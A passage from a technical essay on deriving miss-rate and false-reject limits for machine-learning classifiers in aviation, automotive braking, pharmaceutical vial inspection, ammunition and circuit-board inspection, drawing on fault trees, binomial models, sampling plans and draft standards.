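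On the vial line, a miss rate of 0.2% corresponds to two escapes a year. But a cracked vial can also escape if the classifier flags it and the reject arm then fails to remove it. An OR gate combines these two causes, so the limit of two escapes a year has to cover both. If the limit is split equally, the arm may leave behind 1 cracked vial in 1,000, and the classifier's limit falls to 0.1%, or one escape a year. The split can also be unequal. If the arm left behind only 1 in 10,000, it would account for 0.1 escapes a year, leaving 1.9 for the classifier.

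March 2024 guidance from the European aviation regulator, EASA, describes the same calculation from the bottom up. Developers take the model's measured error rates, add a margin for the difference between test data and real use, and convert the result into a probability of failure. They then work out how later processing changes that probability. They also look for parts of the operational domain where errors are unusually frequent, and add safeguards or restrictions there. If the required margins are too large, they have to change the training or the system around the model.

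### A worked example: reading No Entry signs

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through such a calculation for an aircraft braking aid. A camera films the ground ahead while the aircraft taxies, and a neural network checks each image for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas of an airport. When the system confirms a sign, it warns the crew. The aid can also brake automatically, but Pai leaves that function out.

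Pilots remain responsible for seeing the signs, so the aid is only a backup. In an earlier study of the system, Dmitriev and colleagues therefore classed a failure of the alert as minor, which allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. In their fault tree, they allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to misses by the learned component. For an average flight of four hours, this is 10⁻⁴ per hour, a tenth of the total allowed. An average flight encounters two signs, so they halved the per-flight figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. Pai keeps this as the target for each taxi operation, which is one approach to a sign in the model.

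Pai also corrects the tree, in which Dmitriev and colleagues had equated a missing alert with a loss of the alert function. An alert can also be missing while every device is working normally, because the network did not recognise the sign.

The next step is to convert the error limit per sign into a limit per image. An aircraft taxiing at the top speed of 30 knots covers about 46 metres in the three seconds that the pilot needs to react, and another 20 metres while braking. The system has to start detecting the sign at 85 metres, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The network processes 12 images in that time. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, which need not be consecutive. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more.

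If p is the miss rate per image and each image is an independent trial, the binomial formula gives the chance of missing the sign:

P = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12.

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images fail. For p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the other five terms raise P to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the 2 × 10⁻⁴ target. P reaches the target when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which leaves some margin.

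Dmitriev and colleagues used a different approximation, the Poisson distribution, and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image with at least 5 detections. The binomial formula gives 4 missed signs in 10,000 for that combination, twice the target.

Pai then calculates how many images a test needs. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a measured average can stray from the true one, gives

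n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and the true miss rate, and δ is an upper limit on the chance of exceeding it. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 1 in 1,000, which gives 26,393 images. With that many, a measured miss rate of 0.1 would almost certainly mean a true rate below 0.112. The inequality holds for any distribution of errors, so it requires more images than methods with narrower assumptions would. It still assumes that the images are independent.

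### How much depends on independence

A network that misses one image in ten is supposed to miss only one sign in 20,000. This 2,000-fold improvement comes entirely from the assumption that a miss on one image does not make a miss on the next more likely.

The assumption that errors are independent is implausible for 12 pictures of the same sign, taken within about a second in the same light and through the same lens. If the errors were fully correlated, the network would either detect the sign in all 12 images or miss it in all 12. A miss rate of 0.1 per image would then mean a miss rate of 0.1 per sign, which is 500 times the target.

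A much weaker correlation is enough to exceed the target. Suppose the sun is low in 1% of approaches and the network misses the sign in every image from them, while in all other approaches it misses the sign in 9.1% of images, independently. Its overall miss rate per image is still 10%, but it misses at least 1 sign in 100, which is 50 times the target. To meet the target, low-sun approaches would have to make up fewer than 2 in 10,000 of all approaches, however well the network performed in the others.

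Stricter targets also change the formula's result suspiciously little. If the failure were major instead of minor, the target would be a hundred times lower, at 2 × 10⁻⁶, but the permitted miss rate per image would only fall from 0.124 to about 0.06. This implies that halving the errors on single images makes a system a hundred times safer, which few engineers would accept.

Pai concedes that successive images are correlated, so the independence condition for the binomial model is not met. Pai still defends the requirements on the ground that they meet the target by construction, but this defence is weak because the construction assumes independence. Pai's better defence is that the model is used only to set requirements and cannot be used to verify them. Pai lists ten requirements, starting with the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the whole component, and holds that developers must test against all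 of them with realistic, correlated images.

A test that counts whole approaches would reveal the low-sun problem, but it would need about 15,000 approaches with no missed signs to show with 95% confidence that the rate of missed signs is below 2 × 10⁻⁴. A team that ran such a test would have little need for the per-image limit. A network that always missed the five most distant images and always detected the other seven would have a miss rate of 42% per image, yet it would confirm every sign. The per-image limit of 0.1 is a useful goal during development, but meeting it is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting the safety target.

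### The missing false alarms

Pai's calculation covers only approaches where a sign is present. The component's budget is meant to cover false alerts as well as missed signs, and Pai acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic.

The effect on the miss rate is small. If missed signs got only half of the 2 × 10⁻⁴, the limit per image would fall from 0.124 to about 0.111, and the requirement of 0.1 would still satisfy it. The omission matters more for the confirmation rule. The table gives the highest permitted miss rate under three rules, and the chance of a false alert if the network wrongly detects a sign in 10% of images that contain none. Both columns assume independent images:

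| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest miss rate per image | Chance of a false alert per 12 images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 0.17 | 4.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 6 | about 0.12 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 7 | about 0.08 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The rule of 5 tolerates the weakest network when only misses are counted, but it produces eight times as many false alerts as the rule of 6. False alerts also have many more chances to occur than misses, because an aircraft meets two signs per flight but films empty taxiway for minutes. Ten minutes of filming contain about 500 separate sets of 12 images. With a false alert probability of 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ per set, the rule of 6 would cause a false alert in roughly one taxi operation out of four. The network would need a false detection rate well below 10%, and Pai's requirements do not yet include a limit on that rate.

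### SMIRK: a braking system with two hazards

A Swedish project did set limits on both errors, and its published results also show how strongly errors on successive images are correlated. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe a car emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. They publish its complete safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operational domain is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, speeds of up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

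The system's radar reports any object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network rejects objects that differ too much from the training images. If the object passes both checks and a few plausibility rules, the car brakes at full power.

The project's risk assessment found two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for nothing. Missing a pedestrian has very severe consequences, but the driver can still brake. Needless braking is somewhat less severe but can still be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. Car makers call the driver's ability to prevent harm controllability. The factor u corresponds to it and is higher when the driver can do less, so u is well below 1 for a missed pedestrian and close to 1 for needless braking.

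Borg and colleagues turned the two hazards into numerical requirements and tested them on 208,884 simulated images that the developers had not used. The main results were:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
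| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentages are of all images in the given range, including the few without a pedestrian. Among images that show a pedestrian, the miss rate with the filter is 3.4%.

Borg and colleagues did not derive any of these limits from a tolerable number of accidents. They took the 93% from an example in AMLAS, safety guidance from the University of York, and confirmed in trials that it suited their system. They based the limits of 7% and 0.1% on earlier research. Trials can show that a detector can reach 93%, but showing that 93% is safe enough would have required estimates of how many pedestrians a car meets, how often the driver brakes in time, and how often a collision kills.

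Without the filter, the detector exceeded the limit on false detections. Adding it reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but increased missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues accepted this because both results were within the limits. Judging whether the filter made the car safer would require an estimate of how much harm each type of error does.

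The added misses were also unevenly distributed. Of the 2,762 pedestrian images that the filter wrongly rejected, 2,546 showed the only adult man in the test set, a construction worker. The training images had included no construction worker. All the added misses were within 50 metres, where he appears in about 29,000 images, so the complete system missed him in about 9% of those images. That exceeds the 7% limit, although the average for all pedestrians is well below it. Borg and colleagues examined children as the most difficult group and found that the system met the requirements for them, but they published no such check for the worker.

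The system also passed the fourth requirement only under the looser reading. The requirement is that 99% of five-image sequences have no more than one miss, but the test accepted 97%, and the system achieved 97.7%.

These sequences allow a direct check of the independence assumption. Within 80 metres, the detector alone missed 0.14% of pedestrian images. If misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-image sequences would contain two or more. The observed share was 0.13%, about 70 times as high. With the filter, misses were more common and the observed share was about six times the prediction. The gap arose partly because misses happened under particular conditions. The detector missed 16% of figures only partly in the frame, and a person at the edge of one image is usually still near the edge a tenth of a second later. The factor of 70 does not carry over to Pai's example, which involves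 different images and a different task from SMIRK's, but it shows how far off the binomial formula can be even in a clean simulation.

Borg and colleagues also tested the whole car in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. The car started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of those two, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it was travelling at 16 metres per second, and the brakes had barely slowed it before impact. The classifier's miss rate across the 25 scenarios was zero, so the collisions came from the other factors in the chain. In 13 further scenarios with objects such as cones and cubes, the car never braked.

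### Whether software can have a failure probability

Pai puts a neural network's misses into a fault tree, which departs from normal practice in aviation. Fault trees for aircraft normally leave out errors in conventional software, and the certification guidelines for that software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. The guidelines instead require more rigorous development as the consequences of an error become more serious, on a scale of development assurance levels from E up to A.

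The reasoning is the same as for the software rules in IEC 61508. A programming error is systematic, so every copy of the program repeats it whenever given the same input.

The errors of a frozen neural network recur in the same way, and Pai derives their probability from how often each input occurs. Let w(x) be 1 if the network gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let P(x) be how often x occurs. Then

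probability of error = Σ w(x) × P(x), summed over all inputs.

If a classifier always misses one kind of crack, and 1% of cracked vials have that kind, the miss rate is 1% even though the classifier is deterministic.

The formula would apply equally well to conventional software, but there is a practical reason to treat learned components differently. Programmers can usually correct the errors they find in conventional software, and those that remain are too few and too obscure to measure. Developers expect a classifier to make errors even when it is finished, and they can measure how often it does, so a fault tree that left those errors out would omit a known cause of failure.

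SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the committee's draft aviation standard for machine learning, keeps parts of both views. It treats a deployed model as ordinary software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, but it also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and with accepting some error. The two statements are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its requirements, because a requirement can permit a miss rate of 10%. Someone still has to calculate how the permitted misses affect the aircraft, which requires a probability.

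As the traditional view holds, this probability differs from a hardware failure rate. It depends on both the model and the mix of inputs, so it changes when the mix does. Pai therefore treats it as constant only while the input distribution is stable. Errors also coincide across copies of the model. If 1,000 aircraft carry the same network and one airport has a faded sign, all of them may miss it, whereas worn relays fail in one aircraft at a time. A fault tree that multiplies the probabilities of such errors as if they were independent will underestimate the risk.

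### Standards and drafts at the end of 2026

The main standards for learned components mostly govern how developers derive and justify an error limit, and leave the number to them. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers harm from faulty equipment, and ISO 21448 covers harm from equipment that works as built but performs inadequately. A missed pedestrian usually falls under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. While it was still in preparation, *Crafting ML components in safety critical systems* (Bondavalli, 2024) listed the choice of quantitative acceptance criteria as an open question. The published specification gives no general figure, so a manufacturer has to justify its own for each vehicle function.

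For machinery and industrial equipment, the starting point is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024. It sorts AI techniques into three classes by how far existing safety standards can cover them. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, but its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them.

Aviation authorities have gone furthest in restricting where learned components may be used, but their rules are still proposals. EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, from November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). A draft third issue of the agency's guidance, released for comment in June 2026, extends it to more AI techniques and to more autonomous systems (EASA, 2026). The proposed rules would initially limit how critical an AI system may be and bar safety-related systems from learning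 in operation, according to an agency statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

The draft from SAE International and EUROCAE has similar limits. It covers only models that developers train in advance on labelled examples, and only up to assurance level C. Level C corresponds to major failures, so the draft excludes components whose errors could be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026 the document was still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed 31 December 2026 as the new target date.

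*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains how the European and US regulators' approaches differ. The European regulator, EASA, writes general guidance first, and asks developers for numerical bounds on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. The US regulator, the FAA, works from individual applications. It has agreed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose this function because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, which puts the function at level D, one step below the limit in the draft standard.

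## Setting limits on missed defects and false rejects in factory inspection

Most factories set error limits with a simpler method than a fault tree. They sort possible defects into classes by the harm each could do, and decide how many defective items in each class may leave the factory. They then use that number and the defect rate to calculate the highest miss rate they can allow. They calculate the limit on false rejects separately, because rejecting a good item costs money but rarely hurts anyone.

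### Critical, major and minor defects

The US military specification *MIL-DTL-51400A(EA)* classes a product characteristic as critical if a defect in it is likely to create hazardous or unsafe conditions for people who use or maintain the product. *MIL-DTL-0060982C (AR)*, an ammunition specification, defines two less serious classes of defect. A major defect is likely to make the product fail or materially reduce its usefulness, while a minor defect has little effect on its use.

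On the invented vial line, a cracked seal is a critical defect because bacteria can get in. A bent cap that a nurse cannot remove is a major defect, and a scuff on the outside of the glass is a minor one. A defect's class depends on its consequence, so a scuff and a crack belong to different classes even if they look alike in a photograph.

A classifier therefore needs a separate miss rate for each class. Suppose the line also produces 9,000 scuffed vials a year, and the classifier misses 100 of the 10,000 defective vials. Its overall miss rate is 1%, but if all 100 have cracked seals, it misses 10% of the critical defects.

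Under *MIL-DTL-51400A(EA)*, inspectors check every item for critical defects and only a sample for other defects. If they find a single critical defect, they reject the whole lot. That rule would stop the vial line, because a lot of 10,000 vials contains about ten cracked ones. The rule suits a process that almost never produces a critical defect. Factories that produce them more often have to sort the good items from the bad.

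### Judging a lot from a sample

For major and minor defects, manufacturers have long relied on acceptance sampling. An inspector draws n items at random from a lot and accepts the lot if no more than c of them are defective. If a share p of a large lot is defective, the chance of accepting it is

P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to k = c.

Pai used the same binomial formula for airport signs, where the assumption of independence was doubtful. Here the random draw justifies it.

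Producer and buyer describe a sampling plan by two points on this curve. The acceptable quality level (AQL) is the highest share of defective items that the buyer considers satisfactory as a long-run average. The producer's risk, typically about 5%, is the chance that the inspector rejects a lot at that level. The lot tolerance is a share of defective items so high that the buyer wants to reject nearly every lot that has it. The consumer's risk, typically 10%, is the chance that the inspector accepts such a lot.

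The table compares two plans that both use a sample of 125 items:

| Share of the lot that is defective | Chance of acceptance, up to 2 defects allowed | Chance of acceptance, no defects allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | over 99.9% | 88% |
| 0.65% | 95% | 44% |
| 2% | 54% | 8% |
| 4.2% | 10% | 0.5% |

The plan that allows two defects has an AQL of 0.65%, a common choice for major defects in injectable medicines, and a lot tolerance of 4.2%. A lot with a defect rate three times the AQL still passes more often than not, so the AQL mainly protects the producer and does not guarantee the buyer a defect rate of 0.65% or less.

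Buyers who worry about safety often prefer a plan that accepts a lot only if the sample has no defects. Such a plan still accepts 88% of lots in which 1 vial in 1,000 is cracked. It also rejects more than half of lots with a 0.65% defect rate, so it is practical only for producers whose defect rate is much lower.

Sampling becomes impractical when the tolerable share of defects is very small. If 1 in 1,000 vials in a large lot is cracked, an inspector would have to examine 2,302 vials to have a 90% chance of finding at least one cracked vial. If 1 in a million is cracked, the sample would have to be 2.3 million vials, more than the line fills in two years.

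### When a machine inspects every item

Under a sampling plan, most items leave the factory unexamined. A machine can examine every item, and the number of defects that escape then depends on its miss rate instead of the sample size. The escape rate is the share of all inspected items that are defective and missed. It equals the defect rate d times the miss rate m, which is 10 per million on the vial line.

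Customers receive only the accepted vials, so the share that matters to them also depends on the false reject rate f:

cracked share of accepted vials = d × m / [d × m + (1 − d) × (1 − f)].

That is 10 cracked vials in 989,020, or about 10 per million. The false reject rate has little effect on this figure. If the classifier rejected 20% of good vials instead of 1%, the figure would rise to 12.5 per million, because the same ten cracked vials would be among fewer good ones.

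To set a limit, the company runs the calculation backwards. If it tolerates 10 escapes a year from 1,000 cracked vials, the miss rate may be at most 1%. (The target of one infection in 50 years allowed only two escapes, and therefore 0.2%.) The other classes get much looser limits. The defect rates and tolerances here are invented:

| Defect | Defect rate | Tolerated after inspection, per million filled | Highest miss rate |
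|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked seal (critical) | 0.1% | 10 | 1% |
| Bent cap (major) | 0.5% | 500 | 10% |
| Scuffed glass (minor) | 2% | 10,000 | 50% |

Drug manufacturers still commonly inspect a sample of the accepted vials by hand. This check can reveal a gross failure, such as a reject arm that has stopped working, but it cannot confirm the escape rate. If 10 in every million accepted vials were cracked, a sample of 125 would include a cracked vial in about one lot out of 800.

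### One in a million

Ammunition can stay in storage for decades before use, so a defect may cause harm long after manufacture. In the US Army's *Clear requirements, level playing field*, Jorge Munoz of Picatinny Arsenal says the aim is a one-in-a-million chance that a defect leaves the production facility.

*MIL-DTL-0060982C (AR)* turns this aim into arithmetic. For each critical defect, the product of the defect rate and the inspection equipment's miss rate must be less than one in a million. The specification also caps each factor. Without special approval, the defect rate may not exceed 1%, and the miss rate may not exceed 1 in 500. A manufacturer at both caps would have 20 escapes per million, so it has to do much better on at least one of them:

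| Defect rate | Miss rate at which escapes reach one per million | Highest miss rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.05% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |

The last row shows that the cap rules out poor inspection even when the process is very good. This is sensible because processes can get worse without warning.

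The vial line has a defect rate of 1 in 1,000, so under this rule its classifier could miss no more than 1 cracked vial in 1,000. One cracked vial a year would then escape detection instead of ten. The limit could be stricter, because the rule uses the worst case, the largest defect rate the manufacturer expects in any month or lot. If cracks reached 1 in 200 in a bad month, the permitted miss rate would fall to 1 in 5,000.

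The specification also covers cases where the assumption about the defect rate fails. If the rate exceeds the declared maximum, the manufacturer must stop producing that feature until it has found and corrected the cause. It must also reject and re-inspect everything it made in that period. ARDEC's *Critical Characteristics (Six Sigma)* (2010), a contract clause from the Army's armament research centre, requires contractors to design their processes to prevent critical faults.

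To demonstrate a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the manufacturer runs at least 700 defective parts or reference pieces through the equipment, which must reject all of them. A machine exactly at the limit would pass this test about half the time. The test can still take months. Thorsten Roberts, also of ARDEC, describes equipment that took about an hour per inspection, and at that speed 700 trials would take four months of working days.

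A manufacturer may also use several machines and multiply their miss rates, although that is only correct if they miss different items.

Specifications differ in how binding they make the rule. *MIL-DTL-0060982C (AR)* uses "shall" throughout, whereas *MIL-DTL-0045585E (AR)* uses "should" in nearly the same passage. Both passages are in section 6, which US defence specifications normally reserve for explanatory notes, so a buyer who wants to enforce the rule should put it in the contract.

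### How many good items a factory can afford to reject

The limit on false rejects depends on what happens to a rejected item. If the factory scraps it, the limit follows from the value of the lost product. Suppose a filled vial costs £15 to make and the company is willing to write off £75,000 a year. It can then discard 5,000 of its 999,000 good vials, a false reject rate of 0.5%. The present classifier has a rate of 1%, which would cost about £150,000 a year.

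If people re-inspect the rejects, the limit depends on how many they can handle. Let N be the number of items inspected in a year and R the number of rejects that the inspectors can recheck. Then

f ≤ [R − N × d × (1 − m)] / [N × (1 − d)].

Inspectors can check 36,000 rejected vials in 100 hours at ten seconds each. Of these, 990 are correctly rejected, so at most 35,010 can be good, which limits the false reject rate to 3.5%.

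Rechecking thus permits a false reject rate seven times as high, but it may put cracked vials back on the line. If the inspectors miss 5% of cracked seals, they will return about 50 of those 990 vials to the good stock, raising escapes from 10 a year to about 60.

This danger helps to explain why regulators treat the two errors differently. Drug manufacturers must follow rules called good manufacturing practice (GMP). *Automated Visual Inspection*, a note on GMP and false rejects, finds no requirement to limit them, because discarding a good vial poses no risk to patients. It warns that the US medicines regulator, the FDA, could regard a manual recheck of rejects as "testing into compliance", or repeating a test until the product passes.

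The note still advises manufacturers to set a limit. A machine that keeps rejecting good vials is making a systematic error, and an official inspector may conclude that it was never fit for the job. If the machine exceeds the limit, the manufacturer should look for the cause and reinspect the whole batch if it can justify this.

A factory could also assign a cost to each missed defect and each false reject, then choose the decision threshold with the lowest total cost. For critical defects, though, manufacturers usually set the limit on misses first and then reduce false rejects as far as that limit allows.

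### The Knapp test and its human yardstick

Drug manufacturers can also set the limit by requiring a machine to do at least as well as the people it replaces. They usually use the Knapp test, which Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner published in 1980. An inspector who sees the same vial twice may accept it once and reject it once, so each vial has a probability of rejection. The manufacturer estimates this probability by having several inspectors examine the vial many times, for example 50 times in all.

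Vials that the inspectors reject at least 70% of the time form the reject zone. Those they reject less than 30% of the time form the accept zone, and the rest form a grey zone. The machine then inspects the same vials repeatedly and passes if its average rejection rate in the reject zone is at least as high as the inspectors'.

Five invented vials show how this works:

| Vial | Inspectors reject it | Machine rejects it | Zone |
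|---|---|---|---|
| Wide crack | 100% | 100% | Reject |
| Large particle | 90% | 100% | Reject |
| Small particle | 75% | 70% | Reject |
| Faint mark | 40% | 80% | Grey |
| Hairline crack | 20% | 0% | Accept |

In the reject zone, the inspectors average 88.3% and the machine 90%, so the machine passes, even though it is worse than the inspectors on small particles and never detects the hairline crack. The crack does not affect the result because the inspectors rarely notice it either. If the machine detected it every time, the manufacturer would count those detections as false rejects.

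The same thing happens with particles. According to *Automated Visual Inspection*, machines can detect much smaller particles than people can, so they reject vials that inspectors consider good. Manufacturers then adjust the machine to ignore particles too small for a person to see. That may be reasonable for harmless specks, but doing the same for cracks would make the machine miss the cracks that inspectors miss.

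Matching human inspectors also doesn't guarantee that a machine meets the tolerable risk. The inspectors in the example miss about 12% of the defects in the reject zone. At that rate, the vial line would have 117 escapes a year, more than ten times the limit of 10.

For cracked seals, a manufacturer can avoid part of the problem by using a leak test to decide which vials are defective. The manufacturer can then measure the miss rates of both the inspectors and the machine against the same independent standard.

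### What draft Annex 22 would add

The draft European and PIC/S rules for AI in medicine manufacturing would make comparison with the old process a general requirement, and manufacturers would have to set the criteria before testing. They would also have to divide the inputs into subgroups where relevant, for example by defect type and severity, site or equipment. PIC/S wants every subgroup to have enough test cases for adequate statistical confidence, and allows the criteria to differ between subgroups.

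Whether a manufacturer uses separate criteria can decide the outcome. Suppose human inspectors miss 44 of 900 wide cracks and 6 of 100 hairline cracks, while the classifier misses one wide crack and nine hairline ones:

| | Inspectors' miss rate | Classifier's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wide cracks | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Hairline cracks | 6% | 9% |
| All cracks | 5% | 1% |

The classifier easily passes a criterion for all cracks together and fails one for hairline cracks. The draft requires an expert in the process to choose between these criteria before seeing any results, because knowing which one the classifier passes could influence the choice.

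Several other clauses make it harder to pass by adjusting the test. Developers must not have access to the test data, and the manufacturer must record how many times it has used the data. Vials used in training must not normally appear in the final test. If the manufacturer leaves out any test data or the model fails to meet a criterion, the manufacturer must investigate and justify this in writing.

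The draft could indirectly limit false rejects, because it allows manufacturers to choose specificity as a test measure. If they do, the rule against a decrease applies to specificity too, so the classifier must not reject more good vials than the inspectors did.

The draft has moved slowly. In April 2026, Brendan Cuddy of the European Medicines Agency reported that the agency had finished reviewing the comments on it (Paris, 2026, *European GMP Regulations*). Many opposed the draft's ban on generative and continuously learning models in critical uses. The agency held a workshop on the proposed ban on 30 June and 1 July, according to its *Good manufacturing practice* page. The ban does not affect a frozen inspection classifier that always gives the same output for the same image.

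The European Medicines Agency's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) schedules the final text of the annex to go to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. On 25 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described the annex as unfinished. At the start of December 2026, it was not yet in force, but manufacturers could use it as a guide to what inspectors may soon expect.

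### Measuring the people first

To apply the rule against a decrease, manufacturers will need to measure how well their current inspectors perform, as the consultant Sachin Bhandari points out in Pharmaceutical Online. The result depends on which units are in the test kit. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025), a study of inspection in the manufacture of high-risk medical devices such as pacemakers and heart valves, describes the recommended mix. Ideally, 25% to 50% of the units are defective, and the defects include both marginal and obvious cases. The share of marginal defects also affects the result. If inspectors miss 20% of marginal defects and 1% of obvious ones, their miss rate is 10.5% on a kit with equal numbers of each and 2.9% on a kit where one defect in ten is marginal. A manufacturer could make the baseline look good or bad by choosing the kit,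 so it has to test the inspectors and the machine on the same one.

Even a fair kit probably overstates how well inspectors do in daily work. Psychologists have found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and cracked vials are far rarer in production than in any kit. A frozen classifier gives an image the same score however rare defects are. A machine that only matches the inspectors on the kit may therefore do better than they do in production.

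An accurately measured baseline may still be poor. If a factory's inspectors miss 12% of cracked vials, a rule that a classifier must do no worse than the inspectors lets it miss 12% too. Zanon Diaz and colleagues cite an estimate that human error contributes to about a third of all nonconformances in the manufacture of medical devices and medicines. That figure covers more than inspection, so it doesn't establish how often inspectors miss defects, but it is a reason to check.

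The device industry also uses a criterion that does not depend on human performance. For high-risk inspections, manufacturers typically have to show with 95% confidence that the method misses at most 1% of defects. Because this criterion does not account for the defect rate, it does not limit how many defective units pass inspection.

The safest course is to calculate both limits and apply the stricter one. If the vial company tolerates a miss rate of 1% and its inspectors miss 5%, the classifier's limit is 1%. If the inspectors miss only 0.5%, the limit should be 0.5%, because otherwise the classifier could let more cracked vials reach patients than the inspectors do.

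### Agreeing the limits with the supplier

A factory that buys an inspection machine has to write its error limits into an agreement with the supplier. *Acceptance test of classifying machine vision systems* (VDI, 2017), part 3 of the German engineering associations' guideline VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632, covers this step. The two parties should define the measures of classification performance, set a limit for each, and test them empirically when the buyer accepts the machine. They should include the definitions, limits and test procedure in the written specifications. The main measures are the miss rate, which the guideline calls the false accept or slip-through rate, and the false reject rate.

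The guideline works through typical cases, including packs of tablets in which each tablet has its own pocket, because inspection tasks differ too much for one scheme to suit every machine. VDI distinguishes between verdicts on single locations, such as a pocket, and the verdict on the whole part. The difference matters when the parties set limits. Suppose a pack has ten pockets and the machine rejects the pack if it flags any of them. A false reject rate of 0.1% per pocket then becomes about 1% per pack, if the errors are independent. If the contract specifies only "0.1%", the parties may disagree about whether the limit applies to pockets or packs, which changes the permitted rate by a factor of ten.

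The guideline also separates acceptance of the machine from the buyer's own approval of the whole inspection process, which may take the production process into account. This division is sensible because a supplier can promise a miss rate on agreed samples but not an escape rate, which also depends on how many defective items the buyer produces.

### Circuit boards: passing the test and failing afterwards

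In their study of solder inspection, Pfab and Rothering set limits on both missed defects and false rejects in advance and then kept testing. Of the four earlier studies of this task that they discuss, three had no success criterion. The fourth aimed for no missed defects but had no goal for reducing manual checks.

About 80 of every 10,000 flags from the optical inspection system were real defects. The requirement was to clear at least 40% of the false alarms, which avoids at least 3,968 needless checks, and to miss at most 1% of the defects, which is fewer than one. At those limits, the factory avoids about 5,000 checks for each defect it lets through.

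Pfab and Rothering sorted their records by time. They set aside a random fifth of the older half as a test set and trained the models on the rest of that half. They then divided the newer half into five consecutive slices to imitate use in production, and repeated the whole procedure ten times with different random starting points.

They judged the models by measures that they built around the requirement. One is the largest share of false alarms that a model can clear at any threshold that keeps misses within 1%. Finding that threshold requires the correct answers for the test set, so a factory could know it only in hindsight. Another measure uses a threshold fixed beforehand. It equals the share of false alarms cleared if the miss rate is below 1%, and otherwise it is a negative number that shows by how much the model exceeded the limit. These are the averages over ten runs:

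| Model | False alarms cleared, best threshold in hindsight | Score with threshold fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 92.5% | 0.16 |
| Automatically chosen model | 90.6% | 0.10 |
| Random forest | 90.1% | 0.61 |
| Balanced random forest | 79.6% | 0.42 |
| Nearest neighbours | 47.8% | 0.28 |

XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, performed best when thresholds were chosen in hindsight, but was one of the worst models when they were fixed beforehand. It separated defects from false alarms well, but the procedure for choosing its threshold was unreliable. Only the two random forests, which also combine decision trees, reached the target of 0.40 on average.

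The random forest's scores behind that average varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.42. Such a spread would result if about seven of the ten runs stayed within the limit on misses and three exceeded it. A factory installs only one trained model, so it could then get one that exceeds the limit, regardless of the average.

On the newer data, both random forests failed immediately. The balanced version missed between 5% and 9% of the defects in the five slices, and the ordinary one missed between 10% and 15%. They still cleared about 40% to 78% of the false alarms, so an operator judging by the workload would have thought the system was a success. In the ordinary random forest's worst slice, the factory would have saved about 540 checks for each missed defect, roughly a ninth of the required number.

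Pfab and Rothering attribute the failure to changes in the data over time. The random test set came from the same period as the training data, so it could not reveal those changes. They recommend checking for such changes first, or at least using the most recent records as the test set.

The 1% limit also covers only part of the inspection. It applies to defects that the optical system has already flagged, and that system misses some itself. If it misses a share a of all defects and the model then clears a share s of the flagged ones by mistake, the combined miss rate is

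1 − (1 − a) × (1 − s).

With 1% for each, this is about 2%, even if the person who checks the remaining flags never makes a mistake.

A factory would find it hard to notice the rise in misses because nobody checks the boards that the model clears. People used to check every flagged board, which showed whether the flag was right. Pfab and Rothering suggest having a person check a random sample of cleared boards. In the worst slice, though, 10,000 flags would lead to about 6,500 cleared cases, including 12 real defects, and checking one in 20 of those cases would find fewer than one defect on average.

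## Stating the requirement by flaw size: probability of detection

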